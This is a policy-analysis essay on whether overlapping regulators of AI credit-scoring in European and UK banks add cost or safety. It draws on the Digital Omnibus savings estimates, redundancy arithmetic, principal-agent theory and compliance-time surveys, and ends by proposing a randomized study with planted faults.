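The most prominent figure for AI is the €297 million to €433 million a year that the European Commission expected from its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows how it reached that total.

| Proposed change | Main assumption | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the duty to ensure staff's AI literacy | 222,750 companies that use AI save €1,000 each | €222.75 million |
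| Delaying the high-risk duties until standards are ready | Costs would be 34% higher without standards | €68–204 million |
| Supervising more systems through the AI Office | 62 fewer officials across the EU | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for small mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration for systems exempt from the high-risk class | 1,485 companies save €100 each | €148,500 |

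Only the third row concerns the number of enforcers. It makes up about 1% of the total, and the saving goes to public authorities, not firms. The Commission assumed that without centralisation, 17 countries would each need one specialist and the other ten would need ten each, 117 in all, while the AI Office could do the work with 55. At €60,000 a year per person, the difference is €3.7 million. Specialists who can test AI systems often cost more than that, so the saving could be larger, but salaries would have to be very different for it to become a large share of the total.

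The Commission also expected companies to benefit indirectly from dealing with one authority, but it did not quantify this. The headline total is therefore almost entirely an estimate of what the rules cost, and quoting it as the cost of overlapping supervision is a mistake.

The figure needs care even as an estimate of the rules' cost. The largest saving was based on legislators lifting the AI literacy duty from companies altogether, but they kept a lighter version, so companies will save less. The saving from the delay depends on standards being ready before the duties start. If the standards on human oversight and bias are still missing in December 2027, the bank will face some of the cost that the delay was expected to save.

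The 34% comes from a small survey of companies that had promised to comply with parts of the AI Act early. Without standards, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% a rise of 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Counting the top group at 80% and the next two at their midpoints gives an average of 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. The average among companies that gave a figure is about 57%. The percentages fit a sample of just 15 or 30 companies, which is small for an estimate in the hundreds of millions.

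The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. The criticism is fair in at least one respect, because the Commission counted what companies would save but did not put a monetary value on the harm that the delayed duties might have prevented, such as creditworthy applicants being refused loans before December 2027.

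The Commission's older estimates for the AI Act also measure the cost of complying with the rules. For a company that follows ordinary business procedures, it put the theoretical maximum cost at around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Across the EU, it expected high-risk duties to cost providers €100 million to €500 million a year and verification about €100 million more. It has since said no reliable calculation exists, because most of the Act had not started to apply.

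The same document's section on the single portal for incident reports gives a better idea of what having several enforcers costs. The Commission assumes that one report costs €440 and that a portal would halve this. Across the EU, that would save about €295,000 a year if companies keep reporting some 1,340 incidents, or €41.5 million if they report all of an estimated 188,800. For the bank with the faulty name-matching update, the cost of a report is probably a smaller problem than the demand on its staff. Companies told the Commission that reporting takes up the time of the people trying to deal with the incident.

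### What firms say holds them back

Surveys show that companies worry about having several authorities, but usually worry more about unclear rules. Among the 44 companies that answered the Commission's survey of early compliers, 57% expected divided governance to be a challenge, while 75% complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Smaller companies, which the Commission asked separately, mentioned divided governance less often. Among them, 13% didn't know which authority was responsible and 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication, while 30% were unsure what the Act covers and which rules apply.

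The two groups probably differ because of company size. Nearly half of the early compliers had more than 750 employees, and a large company is more likely to sell in several countries and deal with several authorities in each. A small company first has to find out whether the Act applies to it, and only then who enforces it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported a survey of firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), firms saw data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on AI. Rules on resilience, cybersecurity and outside suppliers came next, along with the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Because the ranking compares rules, it doesn't measure how much of the burden comes from having the Information Commissioner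 enforce data protection and the financial regulators enforce the other rules.

The two regulators published their newest survey on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full version. It found that 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though different firms answered in the two years. Forty percent named information security and resilience as a major constraint on AI from outside suppliers, and 34% named the lack of insight into the suppliers' systems. Merging the regulators would solve neither problem, because a bank would still have to know how a licensed model works.

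Some of the delay starts inside the banks. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings in late 2025, identifies cautious risk departments and traditional ways of validating models as obstacles to new AI systems. Participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for special AI rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Banks may be reluctant to criticise their own supervisor to its face, but CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reached a similar result. It surveyed 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators, and named data quality, old computer systems and access to talent as the persistent constraints.

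A bank's risk department is cautious partly because it expects questions from supervisors, so these internal delays are partly due to regulation. Still, nothing in the surveys suggests that removing one authority would speed up most AI projects by much.

### The arithmetic of a second authority

In 1969, when administrative reformers treated duplication as waste, the political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in his article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He borrowed from engineering the idea that a system with spares can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts fail independently. He saw the same principle in American government, where the states and federal institutions, the two chambers of Congress, and the courts can each make up for another's failure.

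If banks' AI systems have 1,000 faults, one authority that misses 20% of them leaves 200 undetected. A second authority that also misses 20%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would reduce that to 40, or 4% of the total. A third with the same miss rate, also independent, would reduce it to 8.

The first authority finds 800 faults, the second adds 160 and the third adds only 32, though each may cost the bank and the taxpayer about as much as the one before. The third might be worth having if those 32 faults were scoring systems that each turned away thousands of people because of their surnames, but not if they were wrongly worded letters.

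Landau's argument weakens if the authorities rely on each other. A financial supervisor with too few inspectors might leave bias to the equality body, while the equality body assumes that the supervisor has tested the model. If each then misses 40% of faults, the two together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). That is four times as many as when each misses 20%, but still fewer than the 20% that one careful authority would miss alone. Two authorities do worse than one careful authority only when each misses more than about 45% (0.447 × 0.447 ≈ 0.2).

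That is a wide margin, but nobody has measured these rates for authorities that supervise AI. The American bank study can't supply them either, because state and federal examiners both inspected every bank in it. We therefore can't tell whether the state supervisors were lenient by habit or because they knew a federal examiner would come next.

More authorities also raise more false alarms. If each independently objects to 5% of sound systems, and any one of them can stop a system, two authorities block almost 10% of sound systems and five block about 23%. Companies notice this drawback most, but it also harms customers, since a bank that withdraws a good scoring system may go back to a worse one.

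The calculation holds only for authorities that look for the same kind of fault. A prudential supervisor that checks only default rates does almost nothing to help find discrimination. The five authorities in the loan case mostly divide the work, so removing one would usually leave part of it undone, whereas Landau's model assumes that another would take over.

Authorities actually duplicate each other's work only on particular faults, such as ethnic bias, which concerns the equality body, the market surveillance authority and sometimes the data protection authority. The two Finnish rulings on Svea Ekonomi involved another such fault, the use of age.

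### Faults that neither authority can see

The assumption most likely to fail is that the authorities make mistakes independently. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 faults are invisible to both authorities, and that each still misses 200 in all. Each then misses 100 of the 900 visible faults, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both authorities miss one in 81 of the visible faults, or about 11. With the 100 invisible faults, the total missed by both is about 111, almost three times the 40 expected if all their mistakes were independent.

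| Two authorities | Each misses | Together they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4% |
| Independent, but each relies on the other | 40% | 16% |
| With 10% of faults invisible to both | 20% | 11% |
| With 10% invisible to both, and each relies on the other | 40% | 20% |

In the last row, two authorities catch no more than one careful authority would. Their shared blind spot lowers the break-even point from about 45% to 40%.

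Supervisors of the same AI system can miss the same faults for several reasons. They may read the same technical documentation, which the provider wrote. They may all accept the same harmonised standard and so miss whatever it overlooks. None of them can learn from a bank's loan records whether refused applicants would have repaid. They also can't assume that the bank has found the faults in its own system. DIGIT reports that 94% of the UK firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

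Some of the tools that reduce the burden of overlapping supervision make this problem worse. When the financial supervisor collects one file and passes it to the equality body, the bank avoids a second request, but both authorities start from the same evidence. Joint guidelines give the bank a single interpretation to follow, but if that interpretation is wrong, both authorities will make the same mistake. Sharing documents is still sensible, because most second requests for an identical file reveal nothing new. It is riskier for an authority to accept another's test results without repeating any of the tests.

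An equality body can regain some independence by gathering evidence that isn't in the file. It could submit pairs of test applications that are identical except for the applicant's surname and compare the answers. In the example above, a third authority that read the same documents would find only about 10 of the remaining 111 faults. Test applications would find 20 even if they exposed only a fifth of the hidden faults.

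## Whether overlapping compliance displaces safety work

The team that looks after a bank's scoring system does two kinds of safety-related work. Substantive safety work makes the system less likely to harm applicants. The team tests the system, monitors it in use and fixes faults. Demonstrative work shows an authority that the team has done this, for example by filling in forms, reformatting test results and answering inspectors' questions. It resembles what the OECD calls administrative burdens, the costs of meeting "information obligations" to public bodies or third parties (quoted in Leiserson's 2024 testimony to the US Senate).

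Critics of overlapping supervision argue that each extra authority adds work to demonstrate compliance, which takes time from safety work. If they are right, overlap leaves applicants less safe, in addition to causing the lost productivity that economists have measured.

Some tasks are both compliance work and substantive safety work. A task counts as substantive if it can reveal or remove a fault, even if the bank does it only because a law requires it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends that engineers document their search for a model that treats groups more equally. The search can reduce unfair refusals, and the record can help the firm defend itself in court. British regulators also require the largest financial institutions to withstand simulated attacks on their live systems. The 2025 tests showed that these institutions still struggle with basic security,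 according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

### The displacement argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A team has a limited amount of time and attention.
2. Authorities can check documents more easily than they can check safety.
3. Each further authority asks for documents that the team can't simply copy from an earlier file.
4. The team therefore moves effort from testing to documents.

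Authorities do have trouble observing safety directly. In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020), in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, gave the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even the crews' own company has to phone their supervisor to find them, so nobody arrives unannounced. The same problem arises in credit scoring, where an authority can read a bank's policy on human oversight in an afternoon but might have to watch loan officers for weeks to learn whether they ever question a score.

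How much documentation a team can reuse depends on the authorities. Some rules let one document serve several laws, and authorities can share files. Even where the team can reuse little, overlapping compliance displaces safety work only if the bank doesn't enlarge the team and writing the documents does little to help the team find faults. Critics seldom state these two assumptions, though most of the disagreement is about them.

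### Why people neglect work that nobody measures

The economic theory behind the argument comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which models a principal who wants work done and an agent who has several tasks to do. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

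Let *d* be the hours the bank's team spends on documents and *s* the hours it spends on testing. In a simple version of the model, the burden of this work on the team, *C*(*d* + *s*), depends only on the total hours, and beyond a certain point each extra hour is harder than the last. The authority can observe documents but not testing. If it rewards documents at a rate *a* per hour, the team keeps working until the burden of one more hour equals the reward, so that *C*′(*d* + *s*) = *a*. An hour of testing adds the same burden but brings no reward, so the team does none.

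Documentation can displace testing even when total working hours are not fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. Suppose the team would work 5,000 hours a year for its ordinary salary and divide them as its managers asked. A reward for documents might raise the total to 5,500 hours and still cut testing to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, it can be best to pay a fixed wage and not reward the measured task at all. This result doesn't directly imply that authorities should stop asking for documents, because the bank's situation differs from the model in two ways. An authority usually wants a complete file and gives no credit for extra pages, so the team can return to testing once the file is finished. The bank also has its own reason to test default predictions, because bad loans cost it money. If documents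 displace any testing, the team will probably cut tests for unfair refusals first.

The general version of the model leaves open whether documents and testing compete at all. With the principal unable to observe testing, the best reward for documents is

*a* = (*B*<sub>d</sub> − *B*<sub>s</sub>*C*<sub>ds</sub>/*C*<sub>ss</sub>) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*<sub>dd</sub> − *C*<sub>ds</sub>²/*C*<sub>ss</sub>))

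*B*<sub>d</sub> is the value to the principal of a little more work on documents, and *B*<sub>s</sub> is the value of a little more testing. *C*<sub>dd</sub> and *C*<sub>ss</sub> are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and *C*<sub>ds</sub> is how work on documents changes the difficulty of testing. *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring work on documents.

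Suppose the authority measures documents perfectly, so the denominator equals 1, and let *B*<sub>d</sub> = 1, *B*<sub>s</sub> = 4 and *C*<sub>ss</sub> = 2. If documents make testing harder, with *C*<sub>ds</sub> = 1, the best reward is 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, so the authority should discourage paperwork. If documents make testing easier, with *C*<sub>ds</sub> = −0.5, the best reward is 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2, twice the documents' own value.

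Compliance work at a bank can either support safety testing or take time from it. Requiring a log of which data produced each score makes faults quicker to trace, so it can increase testing. Copying the same log into a third authority's form only takes time. The principal-agent model also assumes a single principal who weighs one task against the other, whereas four authorities that each ask for their own file have little reason to consider the hours they take from work the others care about.

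Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A bank could have compliance staff assemble the files while engineers test the system. This works for forms and correspondence, but often only the engineers can explain why the system behaves as it does. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recommends putting the engineering team at the centre of compliance, partly because compliance staff may lack the necessary technical knowledge.

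### What reuse does to a team's hours

Suppose a team has 5,000 working hours a year, and four authorities each require documents that would take 1,000 hours to prepare from scratch. The first set takes the full 1,000 hours. The other three take less, depending on how much of the first the team can reuse.

| Share of the first file that the team can reuse | Hours on documents | Hours left for other work |
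|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 + 3 × 300 = 1,900 | 3,100 |
| 30% | 1,000 + 3 × 700 = 3,100 | 1,900 |
| 20% | 1,000 + 3 × 800 = 3,400 | 1,600 |

With a single authority, the team would have 4,000 hours left. Overlap reduces that by 900 hours in the best of the three cases and 2,400 in the worst. Removing one authority would save 300 or 800 hours, while better reuse could save up to 1,500 without removing any.

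The middle row uses a figure from American banks. Warren (2024), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity by Eliminating Inconsistent Regulations*, told a congressional subcommittee that banks could reuse only 30% of the documents they prepared for cybersecurity examinations, because examinations differ slightly in scope and timing. Warren spoke for the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, and the figure comes from a survey of financial institutions. Because the figure concerns cybersecurity, it is only a rough indication of how many of their AI documents European banks might be able to reuse.

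The calculation also counts every hour spent on documents as purely demonstrative. If 400 of the first 1,000 hours go into a bias test that the file has to report, the team does 3,500 hours of potentially substantive work at 70% reuse and 2,000 hours at 20%. The 400 hours count only once because copying the result into three more files reveals nothing new.

### Supervision may be why the bank funds the team

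The 5,000 hours are also an assumption. Without any authority to answer to, the bank might pay for a smaller team. If it would fund only 2,500 hours, all substantive, then answering to the four authorities increases substantive work to 3,100 hours when reuse is 70%, but reduces it to 1,600 when reuse is 20%. At 50% reuse, the amount of substantive work is the same with or without the authorities.

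The case for adding another authority is harder to make, because the first authority may already have persuaded the bank to hire most of the team. A fourth authority increases the time left for testing only if the bank responds by funding more hours than the new file takes (300 or 800 in the example).

The idea that rules create safety budgets has some support. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, says that reputation is often the key motive for safety measures where stable rules are missing, and that regulation can spread good practice across an industry. This is the participants' judgement, and they didn't measure any budgets. In credit scoring, reputation is probably a weak motive, because a refused applicant rarely knows how the bank treated others.

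Warren testified that several banks paused or slowed new projects, or their preparations for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had resolved examiners' findings. Others kept to their plans, but their staff worked exceptionally long hours, which in many cases led to burnout and resignations. Staff can therefore absorb the extra work for a while, but a bank that loses experienced engineers may be able to do less later. Warren treats the pauses as a diversion from security, but resolving a finding can mean repairing a real weakness, which is also security work.

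A bank also might not use the time it saved on compliance for safety work. In a survey by EY (2026) and the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, one bank's chief risk officer said that regulatory matters used to consume risk meetings, which now deal with strategy and how to grow the business. This is one person's account, but in it some of the freed attention went to growth.

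AI tools could also loosen the limit on effort. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) analysed answers from 860 Microsoft developers and found that they wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft, including documentation and compliance, but not the craft itself. If an AI tool could convert one test report into four authorities' formats, the hours in the table would fall sharply. The paper also warns of "workslop", AI output that looks useful but leaves the recipient to interpret, correct or redo it. An authority that received such a file might send back more questions than before.

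### What American security chiefs report

The best-known figures on time spent on compliance come from cybersecurity in American finance, where many agencies ask about the same systems. People who want simpler rules produced most of these figures. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) draws on 86 responses to a White House consultation, many from membership organisations. Respondents included the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, and Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and risk adviser. The Bank Policy Institute surveyed its members, most of which have more than $100 billion in assets, at the end of 2023. A witness had given a similar figure at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2017–18 Congress.

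| Who supplied the figure | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Witness at the Senate hearing | Time that he or his security group spent on federal rules | About 40% |
| Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council | Time that many security chiefs spent on compliance | 30% to more than 50% |
| Marsh McLennan, citing "some estimates" | Share of large multinationals' security budgets spent on compliance reports | Up to 40% |
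| Warren, for the Bank Policy Institute | Time that security teams at "several firms" spent on compliance | More than 70% |
| Bank Policy Institute | Time that top executives spent on compliance or examiners' demands | 42% |
| Bank Policy Institute | The same for boards of directors | 44% |

None of these figures isolates the effect of overlap. Warren also reported that 25% of examiners' requests duplicated others or were similar in scope. If such requests took a proportional share of compliance time, a team that spent 70% of its hours on compliance would spend about 17.5% of its hours on them, or almost one day a week. The 70% figure applies only to the several firms that reported it, and Warren gave no average.

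How senior managers spend their time is also a poor guide to what engineers do. Top executives reported spending 42% of their time on compliance or examiners' demands, but compliance functions made up only 5% of the average surveyed bank's workforce. Dealing with supervisors is part of an executive's job, and it doesn't necessarily take time away from the people who test models.

The industry council's figure has come to seem more authoritative as it has been repeated. The council attributed it to "recent feedback" from security chiefs and other senior staff, and the White House summary gives no sample size. The Office of the National Cyber Director also said the summaries did not represent its views. Two years later, Cilluffo and Roberti (2026), in an article for the US Chamber of Commerce, attributed the same 30–50% to a White House study. They also dropped the word "many", so the figure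 seemed to apply to security chiefs in finance generally. The Chamber, a business lobby, was campaigning for simpler cybersecurity rules.

There is less evidence from people with no profit to protect. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, surveyed officials of state governments, which have to meet several federal agencies' security requirements. Slightly more than half said that conflicting requirements had greatly or very greatly increased the time and staff hours they needed. Although these officials would also like less paperwork, their answers make it likely that inconsistent requirements take extra time, but not that security suffered.

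GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026) comes closer to the displacement argument. GAO convened seven industry representatives, each from a different sector. Several said that potentially duplicative requirements limited the time they could spend responding to incidents or strengthening their systems. A few also found federal guidance and free security tools helpful. The report describes the overall impact as difficult to estimate, and a panel of seven is too small to provide an estimate.

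GAO's July report, *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), which has the same main title as the March report, counts the rules instead of asking firms about them. It identifies 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private firms, 80 of which require some kind of report. In finance, 15 regulations from eight agencies require firms to report incidents. Firms' complaints can't inflate this count, but GAO calls the duplication only "potential" because no firm is necessarily subject to all 15. The count also doesn't show how many hours firms spend on compliance.

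### No study has measured this for AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether compliance displaces safety work among AI developers or deployers. The closest research measures only compliance or only safety work, or combines the two.

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States about how they spent their week and how they would like to spend it. The developers wanted to spend less time on "security and compliance". But the survey combined the two in one category, so an hour repairing a security flaw counted the same as an hour filling in a form about it. Developers who spent more time on that category than they wanted did not report significantly lower productivity. Only about 8% of those invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was running a security drive at the time.

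Another survey, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), asked people who build software on existing AI models how often they test for failures. They tested more often for problems in the model's behaviour (average score 3.22) than for problems with data (2.95) or misuse (2.94). These scores can't show whether compliance documents replaced tests without data on how many hours the same developers spend on compliance, which a follow-up survey could collect.

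### What safety research adds

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, a paper on physical safety, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injuries. Safety work is broader than demonstrative work because it includes any safety activity, useful or not. Rae and Provan argue that an organisation's evidence of safety work often takes the place of evidence that people are safe, which is extremely hard to produce.

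In their talk to the inspectors, Provan and Rae gave three reasons why organisations do so much safety work. They want to demonstrate safety to outsiders, show themselves that they care, and keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. Such a document can improve safety only if someone reads it, acts differently because of it and thereby removes a hazard. Provan and Rae accepted that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but said that organisations often don't know when.

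In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrative and social tasks, had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations, and often couldn't explain the purpose of a task. This supports the idea that demonstrative work can fill a safety job. The study doesn't show that the number of authorities was the cause, because managers' priorities also shaped what the professionals did.

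Extra documents may do harm even when a team has time for them. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) argues that procedures that contribute nothing can increase risk by creating negative attitudes. Field workers at one company told Provan that they reported only what they couldn't hide, because they expected criticism for departing from the rules. Engineers at a bank might become similarly guarded if five authorities could read every fault report. Provan has a stake in the subject, since he worked for Forge Works, a consultancy that advises companies on safety.

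Allford's *The process safety audit* starts from the criticism of auditing that followed two industrial accidents in 2005, the disaster at Texas City in the US and the later Buncefield fire in the UK. Serious hazards had existed despite audits, which is good evidence that people who check a safety system can miss danger. But it doesn't establish that staff would have found the hazards if they had spent less time on audits.

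### Documents that expose faults

Defenders of documentation can reply that a well-chosen requirement makes a firm check for problems it otherwise wouldn't. A bank can write a policy against discrimination without opening its data, but it has to obtain data and run a test if an authority asks how often its system refuses creditworthy applicants from each group. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a less discriminatory model almost always exists for those who look for it. Requiring firms to record their search could therefore lead to better models, although a firm could still document a half-hearted search.

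This reply is strongest for the first file and for later requests that raise a different question. For example, a second authority that asks whether an applicant's paid debts still count against her may expose a fault that the first would have missed. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how many requests are new. Warren's survey suggests that most were not duplicates, but a request can differ from earlier ones and still contribute nothing to security.

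Firms also have reasons to overstate what compliance costs them, because a high figure strengthens the case for lighter rules and nobody checks managers' recollections against timesheets. The American nuclear industry has faced this objection. *Nuclear Goldilocks* (Wright, 2014) describes the industry's complaint that regulators' demands were an ever-growing burden and added little to public safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists responded in *Cumulative Effects of Non-Regulation* with the case of Browns Ferry in Alabama, where a 1975 fire nearly caused two reactors to melt down. Regulators adopted fire protection rules in 1980, but more than three decades later the plant's three reactors and nearly four dozen others still didn't comply.

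The Union of Concerned Scientists is a campaign group, so it also has an interest. Its example shows that serious neglect can occur under a long list of rules, and that the number of rules is a poor guide to how much work firms do to follow them. It doesn't prove that nuclear operators exaggerated their costs. Checking that requires comparing predicted and actual costs, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission discussed in 2013. According to Inverso's *Summary of September 19, 2013, Public Meeting on Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, the industry was preparing case studies to test the accuracy of the Commission's own estimates of cost and time. Independently audited figures from the firms' accounts would be better than estimates from either side.

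### A study that could settle the matter

A convincing study would compare how many faults firms find before and after authorities merge the firms' reporting duties. The merger should leave the safety rules unchanged, so that firms have less reporting to do but must still do the same testing.

Researchers may soon be able to study this in the United States. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure firms to report cyber incidents to a federal agency, but the detailed rule was still pending in July 2026. GAO reports that the agency intends to explore letting financial firms satisfy both this rule and their existing duties with a single report. If the agency allows this, researchers could compare firms that move to a single report with similar firms that don't. But the single report might only spare firms an additional one under the new rule, so researchers would need to check that firms'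 total paperwork had fallen.

For AI, European supervisors could run a cleaner experiment once the duties on credit scoring start in December 2027. Suppose that 60 banks agree to take part. The supervisors draw lots, and half the banks give all the authorities one shared file in the first year, while the other half answer each authority separately and switch a year later. Random selection matters because banks that volunteer for a shared file first may already be better organised. The study would need to measure three things:

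- **Hours.** Staff record their time in sampled weeks as substantive, demonstrative or both, and outsiders check a selection of the records. This avoids relying on executives' memories.
- **Detection.** Independent testers plant known faults in a copy of the data that the team monitors, where they can't affect real applicants, and count how many the team finds. Only a few senior managers know about the exercise.
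- **Remaining harm.** Testers send pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in surname, to look for unfair refusals that the team has missed.

Planted faults are necessary because reported faults may rise either because the system got worse or because the team looked harder. If the testers plant 100 faults, they know what share the team found. Suppose that both groups find 60% before the change, and that a year later the banks with a shared file find 70% and the others 63%. The 3-point rise in the other group must have had some other cause, such as better tools, so the improvement due to the shared file is 7 percentage points.

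| Demonstrative hours with a shared file | Share of planted faults found | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Rises | Duplicate reporting had displaced safety work |
| Fall | Stays the same | The bank saved time but used it for something else, or cut the team |
| Fall | Falls | Separate requests had exposed faults or kept up the pressure to look for them |
| Stay the same | Any result | The shared file didn't reduce the work, so the study can't test displacement |

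Researchers should also record how banks use the saved hours. If a bank cuts its team's hours from 5,000 to 3,500 after the change, the savings benefit its shareholders but probably not its applicants. A year may be too short to show how the hours are used, since banks set budgets in advance and engineers need time to build new tests. The supervisors could follow the banks for longer by delaying the second group's switch, but that group would then have to prepare duplicate files for another year.

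Sixty banks might be too few to detect a small effect, particularly if they differ greatly in size. Before they start, the researchers should therefore publish the smallest improvement that would matter and how they will calculate it. The authorities would also have to promise not to fine a bank for missing a planted fault, or the exercise would give staff a new reason to spend time on documents.
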